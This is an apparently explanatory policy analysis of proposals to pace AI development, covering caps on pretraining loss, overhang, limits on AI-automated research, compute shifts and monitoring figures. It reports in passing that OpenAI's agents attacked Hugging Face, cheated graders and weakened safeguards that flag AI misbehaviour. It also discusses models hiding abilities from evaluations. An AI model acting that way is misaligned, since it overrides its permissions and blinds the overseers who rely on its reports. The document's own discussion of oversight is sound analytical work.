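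### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four weaknesses that Pachocki identifies in such limits. Loss is hard to compare between companies, and it is not tied to tests that a developer can act on. It also leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

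Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' losses harder to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and for each model the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens add up to 90. If company A divides the passage into 100 tokens and company B divides it into 125, A's model has a loss of 0.90 per token and B's has a loss of 0.72. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so without an adjustment, Anthropic's models would look much closer to the limit.

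A simple solution to this problem is to divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. In reply to Davidmanheim, OpenAI employees said that adjusting for the difference was not hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also build a common set of test texts fairly easily.

A developer cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can break into a bank or deceive an evaluator. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing what models beyond it could do.

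The unknown floor makes this worse. Text is never fully predictable, because a programmer may choose one of several equally good names for a variable. Researchers commonly describe loss with a formula such as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. *E* is the part that no model can remove. If *E* were 0.60 for OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.40, the same step would remove only 22%. Developers do not know which of these is closer to the truth, so they cannot tell how large a step of 0.08 is.

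### Why the loss began to fall faster

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

METR's other evidence does not clearly support one obvious explanation, that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If models had suddenly become much more capable, scores on practical tests should have jumped too. Two indexes that combine many such tests, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no sudden change at that time.

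Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible explanation for why OpenAI's models improved on tests while their loss was nearly flat. A model can do better on a test by predicting each token better, or by making better use of a long series of tokens, as when it works through a problem step by step. How much each has contributed to the performance of OpenAI's models has varied over time. Progress in using long answers could have raised test scores with little change in loss. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than METR's usual reports.

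A more mundane explanation of the break, given in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it had previously been unable to use. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

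Something similar may have happened with test scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. These one-time speedups look more like two companies adopting the same technique at different times than like AI accelerating the whole field.

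The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be partly an artefact, a concern that Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, but he doubts that this explains the curve. Another concern is that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Researchers later found, using freely downloadable models, that measuring loss on code, web pages or a mixture made little difference.

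If the catch-up explanation is right, the recent rate will not last. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 or 0.07 a year. That is about three times the rate before February 2026 and less than half the rate since. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so he does not treat the recent fall as a one-off.

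### Kaplan's reply

On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, or to explain why it thought loss was a poor measure. Kaplan did both four days later. Anthropic's loss has also fallen. METR thinks it has probably fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

Nobody can compare the two companies' loss values directly, because each company tests its models on its own code. Code that follows strict conventions is easier to predict, so one company's loss may be lower only because its programmers follow conventions more strictly. Kaplan says the slopes of the curves can still be compared, but the slopes also depend on how each company counts tokens. In the example above, an improvement that cut the total from 90 to 80 would lower company A's loss by 0.10 and company B's by 0.08.

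Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it: it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number through their training and test formats, and a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning.

His evidence for the first drawback is a set of models that Anthropic scored on an internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures. The last column below applies a hypothetical limit of 0.90 to them.

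| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The limit would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

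Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the best available estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

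A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. Ivanov is not sure it does, because companies under a cap would move staff and computing power from pretraining into whatever remained unrestricted, and progress at a fixed loss might become faster than in his data. He adds that halving the pace would still be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount.

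Kaplan's warning that reinforcement learning may be "a more dangerous path" is more serious, because it suggests that a cap could do harm. The Hugging Face incident gives some support for this, since OpenAI found that a training run had rewarded cheating similar to what its agents later did. Pretraining does not reward a model for getting round a grader. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to expand reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much further a cap would push them. Pachocki would base the limits partly on "other measurements", which could allow a limit on what companies do after pretraining.

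Kaplan would combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. He wants Anthropic to share data with OpenAI and others, and he sees a role for evaluators embedded in the companies. These measures reflect the danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder to define. Developers can agree on the formula for loss, whereas a company has to choose the tests for each of these measures. A model that recognises a test of its ability to evade monitoring may also hide that ability.

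### A model that never writes the letter Z

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, illustrate how a company could cheat. It could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's average loss infinite, the worst possible score, despite its capability.

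An auditor would notice infinite loss at once, but a company could pass with a much smaller increase. Suppose the minimum allowed loss is 0.75 and a company's model has a true loss of 0.70. One token in a thousand in the test text contains a Z. If the company trains the model to give those tokens a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, each adds 100 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.1. The model now scores about 0.80 and passes, although it is as useful as before for nearly everything.

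Larsen and colleagues suggest two checks. Auditors could read the training programs and data to look for tricks like this. They could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Briefly training the model on ordinary text would probably teach it to use Z again and reveal its true loss.

Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, because this works better. That could worsen the model's score on predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always tell whether such a change counts as cheating.

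This weakness matters less if other measures are just as easy to cheat. Davidmanheim thinks most plausible alternatives would be easier to game than loss, though he agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be simple. A company could also make a model look weak on an ordinary capability test by training it to answer badly. Loss has a definite formula that an auditor can check results against, but companies would still need to be audited.

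### What a one-year cap would hold back

Overhang is improvement that companies have discovered or made possible but are holding back, and could release quickly if a limit ended. A cap on loss creates overhang because researchers can keep finding better training methods without using them in a full-sized model.

Suppose the leading companies agree that for one year they will not go below a loss of 0.76 on a common version of OpenAI's scale. How much they hold back depends on how fast their research continues.

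| Rate of research during the cap | Fall in loss held back after a year | Loss within reach when the cap ends |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as OpenAI since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's average since GPT-3.5 | about 0.065 | about 0.70 |
| As slow as OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 | 0.022 | 0.74 |

At the recent rate, as much progress would accumulate in one year as in seven years at the earlier rate. That is about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-3.5 to the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A company could then jump past the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, without anyone having studied a model in that range.

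The companies would still need time to train the new model. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. If training took four months, a company would reach 0.60 sixteen months after the cap began. Without a cap, and at the same rate of research, it would enter Pachocki's range after about five months and reach 0.60 after twelve. The cap would therefore delay the capabilities in Pachocki's range by about eleven months, and people would then face them together with everything else down to 0.60.

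Research would probably slow down under the cap, because researchers could not confirm their ideas on full-sized models or get help from the better AI that those models would have provided. Larger training runs, rather than new methods, may also have caused part of the recent fall. But the companies would keep buying chips unless the agreement stopped them, so they could start a larger run when it ended. The first row is best read as a bad case.

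Companies could release the overhang gradually. If they lowered the limit by 0.04 every three months after the year ended, models would improve at about the recent rate, and evaluators could study each step. This schedule would be hard to enforce because every company would know it could make a much larger improvement immediately.

Larsen and colleagues see two other dangers. Someone could leak or steal the unused methods, which would speed up developers outside the agreement. A member could also break the agreement and quickly return to something close to the original trend. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a theft by China would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

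Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the limit. An overhang does harm on balance only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained at first, and that faster progress may never happen if the restrictions last. Almost every other way of slowing AI also creates an overhang. For example, companies that moved computing power from capability research to safety work could move it back. Larsen and colleagues would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

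They also doubt that a cap alone would be enough for long. They think reinforcement learning could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build still smarter AI without exceeding the cap. They see this as a reason to add further limits later, and they expect those limits to be easier to adopt if a working standard already exists, even an incomplete one.

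Their support depends on a "reasonable third party" to judge compliance, but neither Pachocki's post nor OpenAI's statement of 30 November names one. Without an outside judge, the company that trained the model would decide whether its loss was genuine, and the example with the letter Z shows how little it would need to change.

Larsen and colleagues are also less worried than others might be about not knowing where to set the limit, because they are convinced that AI development should slow down now and almost any limit near the present level would suit them. Someone who wants to stop only at a particular danger has more reason to worry that loss does not show where that danger begins.

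### Training compute and benchmark scores

Before Pachocki's proposal, rules for frontier AI mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Compute has a practical advantage over loss because a developer can estimate it before training begins from the number of chips and how long they will run.

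Compute has become a weaker guide to capability because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as in an example Anthropic gives, a company can match a model trained this year with 10²⁶ operations using about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

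A more capable model can take less compute to train. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the new state of the art. OpenAI had made faster gains by expanding post-training, which was then only a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with later models, so the compute threshold still has some meaning.

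Loss is a better measure than compute in that it reflects improvements in pretraining methods, since a more efficient method lowers loss even when compute stays the same. But both measures can overrate a model whose developer focused on pretraining. GPT-4.5 looks more advanced than o3 by loss and more advanced than GPT-5 by compute, because OpenAI put most of its effort on GPT-4.5 into pretraining.

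Benchmarks, which are scored sets of tasks, do measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, but they become less useful as models improve. If two models score 96% and 98% on a test of 400 questions, only eight questions separate them, and a few faulty questions can decide which looks better. Lorica notes that loss has remained useful as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. METR had the same problem at the end of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

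New, harder benchmarks help for a while, but a limit that spans several years needs a scale that stays the same. Developers can also train for a known test, and models can cheat on it, as OpenAI's agents did in ExploitGym. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising evaluations, which would make their scores less trustworthy.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would keep compute as the measure but limit the total a company uses to make AI more capable, instead of the amount used for a single model. This would slow the search for better methods as well as their use, so it would leave less of the overhang that worries Larsen and colleagues. But someone has to decide which work counts as capability research, and Westover and Sheffield admit that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather restrict some harmless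 work than let capability research pass as something else. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not use computing power beyond the limit for safety research.

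## Limits on how much AI research is done by AI

Developers could agree to limit how much of their research AI may do, or how fast that research may go. This would act more directly on recursive self-improvement than a cap on pretraining loss, which restricts the model that the research produces. But developers have not agreed on a formula for how much of a company's research AI does, whereas loss already has one.

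### What developers could limit

An agreement could cover any of the five quantities below. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

| What the limit covers | How to measure it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks done by AI | List the tasks, weight them by the time people need for them, and record who does each | Have a person formally sign off on work that AI did |
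| Autonomy allowed | Check logs for what agents may do before a person has to approve | Approve requests in bulk without reading them |
| Compute spent on research | Count the chip-hours used by experiments and research agents | Label experiments as safety work or customer service |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | Compare the compute needed for a fixed score with a year earlier | Hold back the best methods when the auditor measures |
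| Speed-up achieved | Compare progress with an earlier trend, or with researchers working without AI | Choose a baseline that makes the speed-up look small |

A limit on the share of research tasks done by AI does not necessarily limit how much autonomy the AI has. Such a limit could stop a company that lets AI write all its code while people choose every experiment. It could also permit a company that lets AI choose the experiments while people still write much of the code, even though that company has handed over the more important decisions.

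The speed-up of AI development by AI is closest to what people fear, but it is hard to observe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks cannot show how large the speed-up is, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, Tom Davidson recommended that companies track the pace of software progress, test whether AI can complete difficult research tasks alone, and measure staff productivity with surveys and randomised trials.

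A company could withhold AI from randomly chosen researchers and compare their output with everyone else's. This trial would give a fair estimate of how much AI helps an individual researcher, but it would miss gains that appear only when a whole company reorganises around AI. A company racing its competitors would also be reluctant to slow down its own staff.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated research. Nearly all the evidence available to outsiders comes from what companies choose to release.

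### Why the share matters

Imagine a research project that would take people 100 days. AI takes over work that used to fill 50 of those days and does it ten times as fast, in 5 days. People still need 50 days for the rest, so the project takes 55 days and goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI takes over 90 days' worth of work instead, it needs 9 days and people need 10. The project then takes 19 days and goes about 5.3 times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, then

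speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work done by AI | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If people still do half the research work, research can go at most twice as fast, however good the AI becomes. This is the best argument for limiting AI's share, because developers would not have to predict how capable the next model will be. The speed-up rises most steeply as AI's share approaches 100%. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising its share from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from about 9 times to about 50 times.

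Developers would also have to agree on how to measure AI's share of the work. In the formula, it is a share of the time the work would have taken people. If AI does 90% of a project that would have taken people 100 days, and does it ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days and AI is working for 9 of them. A company that counted elapsed time could truthfully report a share of 47%.

The formula leaves out the time that experiments spend running on chips, which a faster researcher cannot shorten. If 40 of the 100 days are spent waiting for training runs, and AI does 90% of the remaining work ten times as fast, the project takes about 51 days, and the speed-up falls from 5.3 to 1.9. AI might raise it by designing experiments that need less compute, or by running ones that nobody would have had time for.

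Checking AI output also takes time. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). A research team that receives hundreds of proposed improvements from AI has to check them too. The formula gives the speed-up at one moment, but a better model can raise both *f* and *s*, so the formula cannot show how quickly the loop would accelerate.

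### Anthropic's three measurements

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. It planned to have embedded evaluators monitor these figures, which it expected to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

For the first measurement, Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. AI "leads" at AL4, which means it does most of a task from a broad instruction while people only supervise.

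The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any of it.

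The index has the advantage of covering all of the company's work, including what people still do themselves. Its weakness as a basis for a limit is that the model being assessed helps produce the score. A model that overrated its own contribution would distort the score even if nobody at Anthropic intended it. If a limit depended on the score, the company would also have a reason to prefer the lower of two plausible ratings.

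A limit that covers only AI-led work could miss much of the speed-up. By the formula, giving AI 26% of the work can make research at most 1.35 times as fast, even if AI does its part instantly. Yet METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Although the two figures have different dates and measure different things, the gap suggests that AI also saves a lot of time on tasks where it collaborates rather than leads.

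Anthropic's second measurement concerns two monitoring systems. One checks an agent's action before it happens and can block it. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 actions. The other reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. People review roughly the 50 most urgent of these.

A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses their bad behaviour. To tell which, testers would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. The 50 transcripts that people see are about one in 2,000 of those flagged, so AI does nearly all of the checking.

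For the third measurement, Anthropic recorded how it divided its compute between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. It calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and a possible way to pace AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute understates the effort. One week is also a short sample, because a single large training run can change the proportions.

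### OpenAI's figures on unaided work

OpenAI counts how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, an AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The company concluded that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

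OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed on 18 November. It used an updated method to estimate how many tasks agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates differed greatly by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An average across such different tasks is a poor measure of the overall pace of research, because the work that AI does badly delays everything else.

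OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents. This alone could have a large effect on the success rate. If agents succeed at 60% of the routine tasks in some time band and 10% of the unusual ones, and a quarter of the tasks are routine, the overall rate is 22.5%. If researchers learn to delegate mostly routine tasks, raising their share to three-quarters, the rate rises to 47.5% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift probably does not explain the whole rise in OpenAI's figures, but the figures cannot show how much of it the shift explains.

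Success rates on delegated tasks leave out the work researchers choose to do themselves. A company whose agents succeed at 90% of delegated tasks may still delegate very little, so a cap on the success rate would not limit the share of research done by AI. It would also give companies a reason to assign their agents tasks at which they fail.

Other figures in the two reports show how heavily researchers now use agents. In October the typical researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, and agents worked an average of about 46 hours (5.7 eight-hour shifts) per researcher each day. These numbers measure activity, and OpenAI notes that spending also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models.

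OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If a team's output were proportional to its size, 60 people with agents would do as much as 100 without, so agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the assumption is crude, but an outside evaluator could repeat the survey at every company covered by an agreement.

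People still seem to supply most of the judgement. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' taste in research and about "AI slop", and they said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher as having "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

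### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's fourth principle for legislation is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Companies would have to wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. He recommended 60 to 90 days and said the delay would prevent self-improvement from "accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

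According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, a frontier model that is "significantly more capable" triggers the rules, which apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security researchers may use it immediately. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment that Anthropic might lengthen, and does not promise to keep it permanently.

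Waiting to use a new model delays a company's research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays the company by 7 days, since researchers can do as much in 14 days with the old model as in 7 with the new one. A 90-day wait would delay it by 45 days. If the new model is only slightly better, the company loses very little time, so the rule slows a company most when a new model would greatly speed up research.

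The wait also limits how many generations of models can be built in a year. Even if training took no time, a model could not begin work on its successor until its wait was over, so there could be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. The largest training runs now take months, so Anthropic's 14-day wait is far from limiting the number of generations today, but it would start to matter if AI shortened the time between generations to a few weeks.

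Two weeks is also a short time to discover a problem. In July, twelve days passed from the start of the agents' message board until OpenAI discovered that they had attacked Hugging Face. A 14-day wait would have left the company two days to decide what to do. Amodei's longer period seems better suited to discovering problems, but he has also observed that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead.

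A company could avoid triggering the wait by improving its models in small steps. If a model had to gain 5 points on some scale to count as significantly more capable, a company could produce four models in a row that each gained 4, and be 16 points ahead without ever having waited. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. It would also have to cover partly trained copies, since a company could use one to do research weeks before it declared the training finished.

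A larger gap is that the rule does not restrict what happens after the waiting period. On day 15, Anthropic's AI could do all the research with nobody directing it, and the company would still be within the limit. The rule makes full recursive self-improvement slower but does not prevent it. The wait also does not get longer if tests go badly. Amodei's other principles are supposed to deal with that, since he wants government or licensed testers to be able to block a company's internal training as well as its releases.

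In June the programmer Jeremy Howard suggested almost the opposite rule, in a post that Willison (2026) shared. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement, but he argued that anyone who does should prefer this rule, because the frontier could not advance "by definition". This does not follow, because a competitor could use the best model to build a better one. His concern about power is more persuasive, since under Amodei's rule a company that keeps its strongest model to itself is the only one that can use it for research when the wait ends.

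### Limiting algorithmic progress

Limits on particular models leave companies free to search for better methods, and AI is taking over that search. Larsen and colleagues therefore want an agreement to restrict both the largest training runs and progress in pretraining algorithms, so that less overhang builds up.

How much an agreement would slow AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from algorithms. In the example from Anthropic's safety policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. If an agreement stopped algorithmic progress, computing power would still grow threefold each year. It would take two years to make the gain that one year brings now, so progress would be half as fast. If the agreement reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from 3 to 1.5 times, the combined gain would be 4.5 times and progress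 would be about 68% as fast as before.

An auditor could measure algorithmic progress by training a small model to a fixed score every few months and recording how much compute it took. The auditor would need the company's best current method, and the company has a reason to supply an older one. The test would also miss methods that show their value only in large models and ideas that exist only in researchers' notes.

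For these reasons, it is probably easier to limit the search for better methods than to limit the discoveries themselves. Researchers usually try a new method on small models before an expensive training run, so a company with less compute for experiments can test fewer ideas. The capability-research budget that Westover and Sheffield proposed works this way. A researcher or AI agent could still think of a better method, but the company would be less able to find out whether it worked. Agents also need compute to run, so the compute they use would have to count towards the budget.

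A restriction on methods would be more intrusive than a cap on finished models, because auditors would need to see the ideas that companies guard most closely. Universities and companies outside the agreement would also keep publishing methods that members could use later. But the case for some restriction on methods grows stronger as AI does more of the research, because a company with thousands of automated researchers and a cap on its models could build up years of unused progress in a few months.

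### Moving compute to safety work

Companies could also keep all their chips busy but devote fewer of them to making models more capable. The think tank IFP proposes that policymakers first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. Companies that pass the threshold would then have incentives to shift compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or researching ways to make further automation safer and society more resilient.

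Moving chips from capability research to serving customers is easier for a company to accept than leaving them idle, because serving customers brings in money. But the company can use that money to buy more chips, and both the new chips and the ones it moved would be available for capability research when the restriction ended.

In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used in the reinforcement learning it tracked fell by 59.2% for models in Astra's class and rose by 17.2% for its other models. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, so the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute under new restrictions "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", and thought discussions of pacing should cover where it goes.

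An agreement that limits only one model, or one kind of training, may do little to reduce the total amount of capability research. Developers would also have to agree on where the freed compute should go, and safety researchers may not be able to use all of it. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for capability research and 10% for safety, and agrees to cut the capability share to 30%. If its safety researchers can make good use of only another 10% of the chips, the remaining 20% will go to serving customers or stand idle.

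People may be the scarcer resource. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leads. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, transfers and the Hugging Face incident. Neither shift depended on what other companies did, and either company could reverse its own shift.

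### A tool that helps both kinds of research

Waiting periods that exempt safety research, budgets for capability research and transfers of compute all depend on telling safety research from capability research. Monitoring training runs is hard to classify, and it is also the kind of work OpenAI's agents do best. An agent that finds the fault and restarts a run after it crashes at night saves the capability team hours. The same agent also detects when a model begins to cheat its grader, so researchers can stop the run before the behavior becomes established.

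A company that classified the tool by its purpose could call it safety research, perhaps sincerely. Classifying it by which team built it would not help, since a pretraining team can adopt the tool a month after a safety team develops it.

One could try to judge AI research tools by their effect, but a tool that speeds up capability and safety researchers equally can still make the situation worse, because some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, such as watching how a model behaves over three months of use. Suppose a company has 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and a tool saves each of them a fifth of their time. This is equivalent to adding 225 capability researchers and 25 safety researchers, so the ratio between the two stays the same. However, the dangerous model now arrives sooner, while the observation still takes three months.

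Regulating each use of a tool makes more sense than regulating the tool itself. Anthropic's 14-day rule does this by allowing a new model to work on security but not on making its successors more capable. Under such a rule, a monitoring agent could watch for cheating during the waiting period but could not restart crashed runs. An outsider could use logs of the agent's actions to check whether it followed the rule.

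Even this does not work for shared equipment. If the agent repairs software that every team uses to run experiments, safety and capability research both benefit, and nobody can separate the two. The safest rule would count such work as capability research unless an outside evaluator agreed to an exception. This would delay some useful safety work, but the opposite rule would let a company exempt nearly anything by finding a safety team that wanted it.

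### The objection that safety needs automated researchers

OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", it wrote in September. If people are too slow to make advanced AI safe by themselves, a limit on automated research could hold back the only workforce large enough to do it.

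This counts strongly against a limit on all automated research, but much less against a limit on capability research that leaves safety teams free to use the best models, as Anthropic's waiting period does. A company under such a limit could still use thousands of agents for alignment research, as long as it kept them from making the next model more capable while the limit applied.

Without a limit, AI speeds up both safety and capability research, but it may speed up safety research less. If AI can do half of safety research and 90% of capability research, and does its share of each ten times as fast as people do, safety research goes 1.8 times as fast overall and capability research 5.3 times as fast. Capability's speedup would then be nearly three times safety's. Nobody has measured whether safety research is harder to automate. It may depend more on judgement, which OpenAI's researchers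 say their agents lack, but agents already do well at routine safety tasks such as monitoring.

Another problem is whether AI agents can be trusted to do research. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. An agent's mistakes in capability research waste compute, but in safety research they can lead people to believe that a dangerous model is safe. People would have to check the agents' work, which is one of the tasks that limit how much automation can speed up research.

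The strongest version of OpenAI's case against a limit is that today's models may not be good enough at alignment research, and a limit would delay models that are. Whether this is persuasive depends on how much current agents could achieve if companies gave them far more safety work. If they could achieve a great deal, developers would lose little by holding back more capable models while the agents do that work. Otherwise, developers would have to build a more capable AI researcher before they knew how to align it, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

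## What a developer would have to show before crossing a limit

A developer that has stopped at a conditional limit needs to know what evidence would let it continue. The proposals of 2026 suggest four possible tests.

| Test | What the developer has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitorability milestone | Monitors can detect misbehaviour well enough to reach an agreed score | Anyone able to run the tests |
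| Safety case | A complete argument that going further is acceptably safe | Whoever reviews the argument |
| Audit | Its evidence and practices meet a written standard | An outside auditor |
| Regulator's judgement | Whatever the law or the regulator requires | A public authority |

Developers could combine these approaches. For example, an auditor could review a safety case that includes a monitorability score, and a regulator could rely on the auditor's report.

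### What monitorability means

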